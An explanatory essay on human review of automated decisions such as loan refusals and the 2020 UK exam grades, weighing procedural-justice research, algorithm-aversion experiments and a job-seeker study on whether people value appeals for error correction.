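# Human review as reassurance in automated decisions

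## What human review of an automated decision is

Human review of an automated decision is the examination of one person's case by someone with the authority to change the algorithm's decision. Many banks, insurers, online platforms, employers and public bodies offer it, sometimes because the law requires it. People mostly encounter it after an unfavorable decision, such as a refused loan, a rejected claim or a suspended account. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject. An offer of review may reassure decision subjects, but whether the review itself gives them good reason to feel reassured is a separate question, and we can learn little about one from evidence on the other.

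Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to decide on personal loans. An applicant fills in the form online, and the model combines her answers with her credit record into a score. The score falls below the lender's cut-off, so the system rejects her application without any member of staff seeing it.

The lender then sends the applicant a notice. In the United States, the notice must in most cases explain the refusal or tell her how to get the specific reasons, according to *I was denied credit. What information am I entitled to?*, a guide from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks. If the lender relied on a credit report, the notice must also name the agency that supplied the report and mention her right to dispute its contents. The applicant learns that a missed payment counted against her. She thinks the payment belongs to somebody else's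 account, so she asks for a person to look at the case.

Human review varies by lender. The British bank TSB tells customers in *Appeal against a decline decision* that its lending team looks at every appeal. The bank asks for supporting documents, considers only decisions from the last 30 days, and may run another credit check.

The reviewer reads the file, compares the credit record with whatever the applicant has sent in, and upholds the refusal or reverses it. The reviewer must be able to reverse it, because a clerk who can only feed the same data into the same model will get the same refusal. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as mediation by someone with both the competence and the authority to change the algorithm's output.

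Some customers say they never got the review they expected. HSBC's guide to credit scoring told customers they could ask for a member of staff to review an automated refusal. A Mr M, whose application HSBC had declined, complained that the bank would not do this. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, dealt with his complaint.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, found much the same sequence of notice, statement of reasons, review and remedy in Australian administrative law, the rules under which people challenge government decisions. They also describe two kinds of review, and the difference matters well outside Australia. In a merits review, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can make a fresh one. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision-maker acted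 lawfully, and can at most order the decision-maker to decide again. The loan applicant wants a merits review, because she doesn't much care whether the lender followed its procedures.

Some invented figures for this lender will be useful. It receives 100,000 applications in a year and its model refuses 20,000 of them. Of those refusals 18,000 are right and 2,000 are wrong, where "wrong" means that a careful person with complete and accurate facts would have approved the loan. One refused applicant in ten therefore has a good case, and at the outset neither she nor the lender knows who that is. (The model will have approved some bad loans as well, but those borrowers have no reason to complain, so appeals won't bring these errors to light.)

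Two easily confused rates describe how review performs on such figures. The reversal rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the decision. The correction rate is the share of all wrong decisions, appealed or not, that review puts right. Even when a lender's reviewers reverse half of all appealed decisions, nearly all of the 2,000 mistakes will remain if hardly anyone appeals.

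### Four ways to involve a person

Firms that advertise human involvement in automated decisions can mean different things by it, and some kinds of involvement do not help an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal.

In *review before the decision*, a person checks the model's output before the applicant hears the result. The lender might send every refusal to a loan officer, or only those where the model's confidence is low. Yurrita and colleagues describe earlier experiments with both designs. The lender starts this review, and the applicant may never learn about it.

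*Review on appeal* comes after the decision and at the applicant's request, as in the case above. If she does not ask, nobody looks.

If the lender allows it, an applicant can also *opt for a human from the start*, so that a loan officer decides instead of the model. This isn't strictly review, because there is no automated decision to change, but it belongs in the comparison because the applicant chooses it.

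*Human oversight* is supervision of the system as a whole. Staff watch the refusal rate, test samples of decisions and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In their law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in an individual decision, from one "on the loop", who oversees the process. Lyons and colleagues note that reviewing single cases, as appeals do, may miss a fault that runs through the whole system, such as a bias against one group, and that an audit, which is a form of oversight, is better suited to finding it. But a refused applicant may have no way to call on the people responsible for oversight.

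So she can start an appeal or, if the lender offers it, choose a human decision from the start. Review before the decision and general oversight are up to the lender.

If a person reviews a refusal only when the applicant appeals, mistakes go unreviewed for everyone who doesn't appeal, and many people don't. Checking all 20,000 refusals before they go out would at least put all 2,000 mistakes in front of a person. Lyons and colleagues report a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about how platforms moderate content. Of these, 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had not. Some who had not appealed did not know how to, and some expected no answer. Complaints from those who did appeal included missing instructions, no reply from the platform and the lack of any human intervention.

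### Decisions that the subject cannot change

A shop manager whose software forecasts sales of 400 coats can order 350, or ignore the forecast and order what she ordered last year. She is a user of the algorithm, and she makes the final decision. Experiments on whether people trust algorithms more when they can adjust them are about users like her.

The loan applicant, by contrast, can't change the cut-off or overrule the score; she can only ask someone else to do it. The same goes for a policyholder whose insurer's system rejects a claim, a seller whose account a platform suspends, and a job candidate whom screening software rejects before a recruiter opens the application. Britain's data protection regulator expects employers to let such candidates contest the result and request human intervention, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Lyons and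 colleagues also distinguish expert users, who can explore a system and give it feedback to reach better decisions, from decision subjects, who need a way to appeal and for whom interacting with the algorithm may not even be appropriate.

Decision subjects can influence what goes into a decision by supplying documents and correcting errors in their records, but the firm still makes the decision. The Financial Ombudsman Service told Mr M that corrections should ensure that HSBC held accurate information about him, but could not guarantee that a future application would succeed. A refused borrower can also try to get round the decision by applying to another lender. Yurrita and colleagues observe that people dealing with a public authority can't do this, because there is no rival authority to go to.

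Another difference affects how far anyone should trust the feeling of reassurance. The shop manager finds out by spring whether the forecast was any good, but the refused applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan, because she did not get it. If a reviewer upholds the refusal, she can't check that judgement against a later outcome. She has to rely mostly on how the review was conducted and who seemed to be conducting it.

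### What the reviewer is there for

The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list correction first among nine roles that a lawmaker might want a human to play, and they divide it into three types. If a lender's model counts a missed payment against an applicant, a reviewer might notice that the missed payment belongs to another person (an error of fact), that the applicant missed it while she was in hospital (a fact the model could not weigh), or that the model marks down a group of people in a way that reflects old discrimination (bias).

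Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. With no human involvement, the system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that claimants often did not check, treated silence as grounds for a fraud charge, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong, which is a very high error rate for a process that includes human review. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers achieved.

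A reviewer may also be there to justify the decision. People want reasons so they can decide whether to accept a result and how to contest it. Many models can't produce reasons that satisfy anyone, but a person can. Crootof and colleagues caution that a human could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate. A reviewer who does not understand why the model refused the loan can still produce a fluent explanation afterwards.

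Another purpose of human review is to protect dignity. Some legal scholars think that having a machine decide something important about a person is degrading, and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting them respond. On this version, a reviewer who approves every refusal without reading it does not protect dignity.

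A reviewer with enough power, information and time to decide can fairly be held responsible for the result. Organisations can also blame someone who had none of these, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for that person.

The rest of the list has less to do with the applicant. It includes taking over when the system breaks down, slowing it down and keeping people in work, but two other items still matter here. A human may be a "stand-in", present to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. Or the human may be an interface, like a call-centre agent who reads the model's decision off a screen. Callers may assume that the agent helped make the decision, and that mistaken belief may itself make the result easier to accept.

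Nearly all of this can reassure the applicant without changing her result. Even if the reviewer upholds the refusal, the applicant may come away with a clear explanation from someone who listened and put their name to the decision. There is little to object to if hers was one of the 18,000 sound refusals, but if it was one of the 2,000 wrong ones, the conversation has reconciled her to a mistake. Reassurance is calibrated when it matches the real chance that review will correct a wrong decision, and a pleasant conversation is weak evidence about that chance. Review can also correct a decision without reassuring anyone, as when a loan officer catches a wrong refusal before it goes out and the applicant never learns of it.

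### The 2020 exam grades

The United Kingdom ran into several of these problems at once in the summer of 2020, when ministers cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. In England, the regulator, Ofqual, had schools submit a grade for each student and rank the students in every subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, relying heavily on each school's past performance. It lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by one or more grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*.

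Ofqual expected some results to be anomalous, particularly for bright students at schools with weak records. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, its chair, Roger Taylor, put the share of grades affected at about 0.2% and explained that Ofqual could not tell in advance which ones to change, so human judgement would have to come through appeals. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading across the four UK nations, also found that there was little human review of individual results before their release, because the regulators were relying on appeals to deal with problems.

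But in England students could not start the appeal themselves. Under the rules in Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020), a school or college had to appeal on the student's behalf. Three days before results day, Cuthbert complained in *A-Levels 2020* (2020) that the grounds were narrow and technical. They covered wrong data, administrative errors and, after a late addition, year groups very different from earlier ones. The process was closer to judicial review than to merits review, because a student with an unfair grade in an otherwise ordinary year group had no appeal.

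Results came out on 13 August. Two days later Ofqual published rules for a new kind of appeal based on mock exams, but it took them down the same night after the education secretary objected, as Taylor told MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided to fall back on the teachers' grades. *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, lists the lack of any process for students to appeal as one of the key criticisms, which is a fair description of the students' position but not of the schools'.

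It is harder to say how much a better appeal route would have helped. Taylor thought no prospect of appeal could make up for the unfairness students felt when, without sitting the exam, they got a lower grade than they and their teachers thought they could achieve. He had an interest in saying so, since it takes some of the blame off the appeals process Ofqual designed. But events in Scotland give his view some support. Cuthbert describes a free Scottish appeals process that let schools argue from evidence that a grade did not reflect a student's performance, and the Scottish government still had to scrap its moderated grades, before England did. Those appeals, too, ran through schools, so we can't tell from Scotland what would have happened if students had been able to appeal for themselves. Taylor concluded that the public will not keep confidence in a grading process unless individuals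 can affect their own fate, by which he meant sitting a fair test rather than appealing afterwards.

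## How a human reviewer makes a decision seem reversible

When the refused loan applicant reads that a member of staff can look at her case, the refusal may no longer seem final to her. She can take comfort from that before anyone has opened her file, even though she has learned nothing about how good the model is.

Perceived reversibility is a decision subject's own estimate of how likely it is that the decision can still change. It differs from trust in the algorithm's accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. An applicant who thinks the model often makes mistakes may still apply without much worry because she expects a loan officer to correct any mistake. Another applicant may think the model is nearly always right but still dread its decision, because she expects nobody to listen if it gets her case wrong. If a researcher asked only whether they trusted the model, the second applicant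 would report more trust even though she is more afraid of it.

Believing that a decision can change is also different from believing that the lender will correct its errors. An applicant who expects to talk a soft-hearted loan officer into a risky loan sees the lender's refusal as very reversible, but she doesn't expect the officer to correct an error.

### What asking is worth

The most straightforward reason to want a review is that it might produce a better result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, connect this instrumental account with research from the 1970s on the control that a procedure gives people over the outcome. For someone who has just had a refusal, it comes down to a short formula:

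*value of asking = believed chance of reversal × gain from reversal − cost of asking*

Suppose the applicant's next-best option is a lender that would charge her £1,000 more in interest over the life of the loan, which a reversal would save her. Finding her bank statements and writing the appeal would take an evening, which she values at £20. If she puts the chance of reversal at 5%, appealing is worth 0.05 × £1,000 − £20, or £30. It is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance is above 2%.

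One in ten of this lender's refusals is wrong. Suppose its reviewers reverse half of the wrong refusals they see and none of the correct ones (these figures are invented too). If she has no idea whether her own refusal is wrong, she might put her chance of a reversal at 10% × 50%, or 5%.

If the model gets worse, so that 6,000 of the 20,000 refusals are wrong instead of 2,000, her chance of reversal rises to 15% and the value of asking rises from £30 to £130. The instrumental account therefore predicts that people will value review more when the system makes more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on job seekers and found that the value of an appeal did not rise with the error rate, which is some evidence against the simple form of the account.

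The prediction is weaker for people who know something about their own case. If the disputed payment makes the applicant 80% sure that her refusal is wrong, her chance of reversal is 40% and asking for a review is worth £380. The lender's general error rate hardly affects these figures.

The formula uses the applicant's own estimate of her chances, and she has very little information to base it on. A lender can raise that estimate by sending a warmer letter, without changing how its reviewers work. Asking for a review would then seem more worthwhile to her, though she would be no more likely to get the loan.

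### Why a human seems easier to move

The formula doesn't require a human reviewer, so a second algorithm that caught half of the wrong refusals would be worth just as much to her. Yet decision subjects generally say they prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, theorise that people want control over the process because control improves their chance of a favourable outcome. On this theory, a human reviewer seems to offer more control because a human looks easier to influence than an algorithm.

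In an online study testing the theory, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review, as predicted. However, this is only an association, because experimenters can't randomly assign a desire for control. People who want more control may also be more used to complaining, or more confident that they come across well, and either could explain the preference.

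The study also found that interaction with the reviewer matters, because it enables influence and ensures understanding. If the applicant with the disputed payment can talk to a loan officer, she can explain that the account isn't hers, find out what would prove it, and notice if he has misunderstood her. She can do none of this with an appeal form that only lets her tick "I disagree with this decision". A chatbot that asked her sensible questions about the payment might let her do some of it. People's ideas of algorithmic reviewers may well have changed since 2023.

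An earlier article, *Challenging decisions made by algorithm* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), suggested that some of this interaction could take place with the system itself. People who could check and correct the information it had used might understand the system better and gain some control over the outcome. The article also suggested that this might reduce the need to contest decisions afterwards. If the applicant had seen the missed payment before the model scored her, she could have disputed it then.

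A human may also seem easier to persuade because people think of models as fixed. Cade Massey, who studies how people use forecasting models, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people tend to believe humans can improve over time while a model stays much the same. He added that neither belief is necessarily true. Massey was explaining why people forgive human errors more readily than a model's, but the same belief would make an algorithmic review look pointless, because a rejected applicant would expect the model to refuse her again.

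People can also want a human reviewer for reasons other than influence. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of written submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, suggests that some calls for human review may come from distrust of algorithms, as well as from concern for dignity and for correcting errors. Few of the submissions considered whether existing forms of review, which were built to catch human errors, would work on an algorithm's errors. A preference for human review is therefore weak evidence for the control theory on its own, and the link between that preference and desire for control is stronger evidence.

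It is also unclear how much the preference for a human reviewer matters compared with other features of a review. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. A borrower may well prefer a human reviewer and still choose a quick algorithmic review over a human one that takes six weeks.

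### Fair hearing or favourable treatment

The belief that humans can be influenced might be a good reason to trust human review. A reviewer who changes his mind when he sees proof that the payment belongs to someone else is doing his job. But people can also influence a reviewer by being charming, persistent or well connected, and the theory of Lyons, Miller and Velloso is about favourable outcomes, which need not be correct.

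In the lender example so far, the reviewers reverse half of the wrong refusals and none of the sound ones, which gives an applicant with no special knowledge a 5% chance of reversal. Suppose she comes to believe that they also reverse one sound refusal in ten. Nine refusals in ten are sound, so this adds 9 percentage points and raises her perceived chance to 14%. Perceived reversibility has almost tripled and asking for a review is now worth £120 to her, although she expects the reviewers to correct no more mistakes than before. Most of her perceived chance now comes from the possibility that the reviewers will grant a loan that a careful person would have refused.

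A worse model makes review more valuable to a refused applicant only if she expects reviewers to tell wrong refusals from sound ones. If she thinks they reverse half of all the refusals they see, sound or not, she will put her chance of reversal at 50% however good the model is.

I don't read this as cynicism. Many refused applicants presumably believe they deserve the loan, so to them a correct decision and a favourable one are the same. But it means we can't tell from a strong preference for human reviewers whether people expect a fair hearing or a lucky break.

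A refused applicant also has little to lose from an unpredictable reviewer, because a reviewer who dislikes her would only uphold the refusal she already has. Someone choosing whether a human or an algorithm makes the initial decision takes more of a risk, since a person who is open to persuasion may also be prejudiced. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, point out that women often experience discrimination in human decisions and may turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral evaluation.

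This may partly explain why people choosing a first decision-maker don't always favour humans. In the survey behind Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, researchers assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm and asked whether they wanted to switch. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article on the same survey, found people especially receptive to the algorithm when it had some practical advantage. The difference in risk can't fully explain people's preferences, though, because the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment put more weight on having a human involved in the original decision than on being able to appeal.

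### When people hold the control themselves

Much of the evidence that control makes algorithms acceptable comes from users like the shop manager with her coat forecast. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran the best-known experiments, published in 2018. They had earlier found that people were willing to rely on an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes, then abandoned it even though their own forecasts were worse. In the 2018 experiments, they let people adjust the algorithm's forecasts.

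Simmons gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of an algorithm that predicts a student will have a grade average of 3.2. People tend to reject the algorithm if they must either accept 3.2 or rely on their own judgement, but they are happy to use it if they can adjust the figure by 0.1. Massey said that an adjustment of around 5% was enough, and that allowing more did not make people keener to use the algorithm. The limit is useful because people's adjustments generally make the forecasts worse, and small adjustments can do only a little damage.

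Wang and colleagues take the result to suggest that people want some control but don't especially want more of it. If people wanted control only to improve the forecast, a larger adjustment should have attracted them more. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) also found that keeping a human in the loop raised the preference for algorithmic recommendations by 7 percentage points.

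The effect may be less reliable than its reputation suggests. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng repeated the test of control over the outcome, where users decide how much a prediction counts in their decision, and compared it with control over the process, where users help decide how the model is built. Cheng recruited online participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The replication only partly confirmed the earlier findings and ran into reproducibility problems. Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its input factors did not. People with both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one.

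Correcting a credit record may still reassure an applicant, despite the result on inputs. Choosing which factors a model uses is a technical decision that affects everybody's forecasts. An applicant who removes a stranger's missed payment from her file is correcting a fact about herself, and she has a much better idea of how that will help her.

How much people value control also depends on what they give up for it. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) varied what an algorithm and a human expert offered, and asked people which they preferred. In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or took the money from their account automatically. Participants marked their preference on a seven-point scale from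 the expert to the algorithm.

Raising the algorithm's return moved the average preference towards the algorithm by 2.4 points, while giving participants the final say over its choice moved the preference by half a point. In the second experiment, 210 people had a real pound to invest, and having the final say made no significant difference.

Dating was another matter. A further 210 people chose who should pick a romantic match for them, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Here the final say moved preference towards the algorithm by 1.7 points and the higher accuracy moved it by 1.3. Schaap and colleagues conclude that the weight of control depends on the context, and suggest that people treat dating as a more subjective matter than investment. That may be right, but the comparison isn't a clean one. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while 95% accuracy is not much more than 75%,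 so control had a much weaker rival in the dating experiment. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, although the three samples it describes add up to 631.)

A loan is financial, like the investments, but refusing one is also a judgement about a person, which makes it a little more like dating. I don't think these experiments can settle which comparison is better. The more serious problem is that their participants had control themselves.

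A forecaster who moves a prediction from 3.2 to 3.3 knows that the change will take effect, so in the formula the forecaster's chance of changing the number is 100%. A refused applicant who sends in her bank statements has to guess her chance, because she doesn't know whether anything will happen.

The finding that a little control is enough is particularly risky to apply to appeals. A small adjustment to a forecast is certain, whereas the nearest equivalent in an appeal would be a small chance of a complete reversal, and most people who appeal would get nothing. If applicants did respond to a 1% chance as they respond to a 30% chance, a lender could reassure them with a review that almost never changes anything. An experiment on adjustable forecasts can't show whether applicants respond this way.

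Simmons gave an example closer to the applicant's position. He said that passengers want a pilot on board, even though autopilot is usually safer and pilot error causes many crashes. A passenger can't touch the controls and relies on the pilot to step in, much as the applicant relies on a reviewer. But unlike a loan officer who upholds a wrong refusal, a pilot who fails to step in may die as a result. Simmons offered the example to illustrate where the research might apply, so it remains a plausible guess about passengers.

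### Whether reversibility is a comfort

All of this assumes that people feel better about a decision when they can still change it. *Decisions and Revisions*, a 2002 paper by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, gives some reason to doubt that. They had students on a photography course choose which of two of their own prints to keep. Some students could swap the print over the next few days, while for others the choice was final. The students who couldn't swap liked their print more. Other students, whom the researchers asked to predict their feelings, did not expect this, and people generally preferred to be able to change their minds.

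Gilbert and Ebert argue that people find reasons to be content with what they can't change. While they can still change a choice, they keep comparing the options and don't start coming to terms with the outcome. A refused loan applicant with an appeal pending might be in a similar state. She can't give up on the loan or settle on a more expensive lender, and she may check her email several times a day.

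If open decisions keep people unsettled, the offer of an appeal may unsettle an applicant whether or not she appeals. The formula leaves out this drawback. On the instrumental account, the offer can never leave her worse off, because she can ignore it if she thinks an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

Still, the students were choosing between their own prints, and nobody refused them anything. It is probably easier to grow fond of a photograph than to accept a rejection, and someone who thinks a decision is unjust may not want to accept it at all. A refusal with no appeal could be worse for that person than the wait. So the photography study doesn't show that offering review makes refused applicants less satisfied, but it does show that people can want a choice to be reversible and then be less happy when it is. That is a problem for any study that infers comfort from what people say they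 would choose.

There seems to be hardly any direct evidence on whether a human reviewer makes a decision seem more reversible. I know of no experiment on automated decisions that measures perceived reversibility by asking decision subjects how likely they think the decision is to change. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier studies of decision subjects have mostly measured perceived fairness. Their own experiment recorded which hiring system people chose and how acceptable they found it. Schaap and colleagues measured which decision-maker people preferred. Any of these measures could rise because people think a decision is more reversible, but also because they feel respected or think a human will decide better in the first place.

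The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell some refused applicants that a person will review appeals and others that a second algorithm will, and describe both reviewers as having the same record of reversals. Each applicant would then estimate the chance that the refusal will change, and the chance that it would change if it were wrong. If telling applicants that a person would review appeals raised only the first estimate, people would be hoping for leniency. The researchers would also need to ask how applicants felt, both when they first heard about the review and a week or two later, while they were still waiting for an answer.

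## Why being heard reassures when the outcome stays the same

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who get to state their case often think better of an unwelcome decision than people who don't, even when the result is the same. They call this chance to speak to whoever decides *voice*. Suppose a loan officer reads the refused applicant's appeal, goes through her bank statements and upholds the refusal. She may still think better of the decision because she got to state her case, although on the instrumental account she has spent an evening on the appeal and gained nothing.

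### Control and standing

The idea came out of research on legal disputes. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose book *Procedural Justice* appeared in 1975, recognised that disputants judge the fairness of both the courtroom procedure and the verdict. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, sums up their argument that people see a procedure as fair when they have process control, meaning that they can voice their concerns to try to influence the outcome. The judge still decides the case, but the disputants have some control over what the judge hears, and on this account they value voice because it might affect the decision.

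Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another reason in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) and developed it in a 1992 article. They argued that people also use a procedure to judge where they stand with the authority that runs it. An official who listens to a claimant and responds to what she said treats her as somebody who matters. On this relational account, having a voice can be worthwhile even when it can't change the outcome.

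Tyler and Lind wrote about authority within groups, and it is unclear how far their account applies to a lender. A woman whose benefits the state has stopped may care a lot whether officials regard her as an honest citizen. A customer comparing online lenders may not care what any of them thinks of her, and if so, a respectful refusal will reassure her less than it would the benefit claimant.

Cropanzano (2001) describes a moral virtues model alongside the instrumental and relational ones. Roughly, the idea is that people care about fairness because they think it is right, even when they have nothing to gain.

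In 1980, Gerald Leventhal listed several criteria by which people judge a procedure, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and correctability. A procedure is correctable if there is some way to change a bad decision, such as an appeal. An applicant might value correctability because she expects to need an appeal herself, or simply because she thinks a decent lender offers one.

### Voice that comes too late

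Ordinary appeals can't distinguish between the two accounts, because the same conversation that shows respect might also change the result. If an applicant feels better after talking to the loan officer, it may be because she feels respected or because she thinks she has changed his mind.

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated them in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave students a task and a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterward, and some not at all.

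The students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still higher ones than the students who had no say. The students also reported how much control they felt they had, and this accounted for some of the effect of voice but not all of it.

The students who spoke after the goal was set had no chance of changing it, so the formula for the value of asking gives speaking a negative value for them. If people valued voice only as a means to a better outcome, these students should have rated the procedure no higher than the students who stayed silent, but they did rate it higher. Influence evidently matters too, because ratings also depended on when the students spoke.

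A defender of the control account could reply that some students still hoped the experimenter would relent. The measure of perceived control should have picked up such hopes, although people may not report a faint hope accurately. A bigger concern is that a goal for a laboratory task matters much less than a loan, so it is easier to accept. Fairness ratings also don't directly measure reassurance, since an applicant can think that her lender treated her fairly and still worry about the money.

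An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Robert Folger reported in 1977 that voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. This is weaker evidence against the control account, because people may still have hoped that speaking up would help when they did it.

People may also simply like being asked. In *SELF APPRAISAL ‘VOICE’ AND PERCEPTIONS OF JUSTICE* (2003), participants in two studies appraised their own written work, and the researchers promised them different amounts of influence over the final evaluation. The more participants appreciated the chance to speak, the fairer they found the evaluation. This is only a correlation, and cheerful participants may have rated everything highly.

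The result still matters. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that procedure and outcome have to be studied together because the effect of each depends on the other. Procedural fairness matters most to people who have had a bad outcome. Almost everybody who asks for a human review has had one, so a reviewer's manner probably affects them more than it would affect a random sample of the lender's customers.

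An appeal differs from speaking after a decision is final, because a loan officer with the authority to reverse a refusal might do so. But if the officer habitually upholds every refusal, the applicant is in much the same position as the students who spoke after the goal was set, except that she hasn't been told that what she says won't change the outcome.

### What people miss in an algorithm

In the early experiments, both the decision-maker and the person affected were human. If being heard matters because it shows respect, a decision by software might fail to show that respect even if it is accurate.

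Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, looked for this in three studies. They showed fictional cases to people in Britain and online. In each case, a computer had made a decision that turned out badly for the person concerned. In one it refused a personal loan, and in another it froze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. The others concerned a promotion, a car insurance premium and the choice of passengers to move off an overbooked flight.

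Participants worried about arbitrariness, and in the loan case they might ask why the cut-off sits where it does. They also objected to generalisation. A credit model scores an applicant by what happened with other people whose records resemble hers, and she may feel that this has little to do with her. Some found the treatment undignified, as the paper's title suggests. But Binns and colleagues report that thinking about the fact that a decision was automated could also soften people's judgement of it.

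Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) titled their article *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver: Respectful treatment and individualized consideration*. Wang and colleagues cite it for the concern that automated evaluation can't weigh an applicant's individual circumstances.

Respect and individual consideration are easy to confuse, but only individual consideration is likely to change a decision. When people complain that an algorithm ignores their circumstances, they may want respect, or they may think that properly considering those circumstances would get them the loan.

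People can object to a system even when it treats groups equally. Wang and colleagues cite 2020 research by Newman and others in which removing group bias did not always make a decision seem fair, because the procedure still overlooked individual circumstances.

### Job seekers and the error rate

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether people subject to automated decisions value an appeal for the errors it could correct. The researchers recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific, an online panel. They showed each job seeker eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by.

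The systems varied at random on six features. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four features were whether the employer offered a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

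Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one, averaged over the others. Job seekers chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time, so an appeal raised the rate by 15.6 percentage points. The table gives all the effects, and its last column shows how much each one changed when the system made more errors.

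| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes the decision, with AI help | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |
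| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 | n/a |

These job seekers valued having a human in charge of the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The audit ranked last, which fits the relational account because an auditor never hears from the applicant. But it fits the control account equally well, because an audit won't overturn the applicant's rejection either.

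The last column distinguishes the accounts better because only the instrumental account predicts that an appeal gains value as errors increase. The effect of an appeal was 15.0 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and almost exactly the same at 30%.

Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether their data ruled out any change in the value of an appeal big enough to matter. An ordinary statistical test could only have failed to find a difference, which can happen in a small or noisy study even when a real difference exists. Before looking at the data, the researchers published a plan that set the threshold at 5 percentage points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the change ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points, which is within that threshold and would also have been within a threshold of 3 points.

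Suppose that part of the appeal's 15 points came from its power to correct errors, and that this part tripled when errors tripled. If it was 5 points to begin with, the value of an appeal should have risen by 10. The value rose by at most 2.2 points, so on this rough estimate, error correction accounted for at most about 1 of the original 15 points.

Afterwards, 92% of the job seekers could say that the error rate had varied. Respondents chose systems with a 10% error rate 64.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% at 20% and 35.7% at 30%. They disliked errors, but a higher error rate didn't make them any keener on an appeal.

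Human involvement didn't pass the equivalence test. Its effect was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. The drop at the highest rate counts against the error-correction account, but it disappears under another standard statistical model, so it is only weak evidence that people value human involvement less when the AI makes more errors.

Comparing the two kinds of human involvement may be more informative. When the AI only makes suggestions, a human can still accept a good application that the AI would have rejected, but the human never sees that application if the AI screens first. Job seekers preferred the AI to only make suggestions, by 3 points, but their preference did not grow with the error rate. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the result for appeals.

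Even so, the arithmetic above depends on respondents believing that an appeal works equally well whatever the error rate, and they learned only whether a review was available. Wang and colleagues point out that people may doubt appeals more as errors mount. A firm that lets its software reject 30% of good candidates may not seem to take complaints seriously. If the number of errors triples but applicants think each one is only a third as likely to be corrected, an applicant who cares only about the outcome will value the appeal exactly as before.

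Respondents might also have inferred from the offer of human review that the employer's system was probably better than its stated error rate suggested. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility too. The appeal would then be valuable as information about the model.

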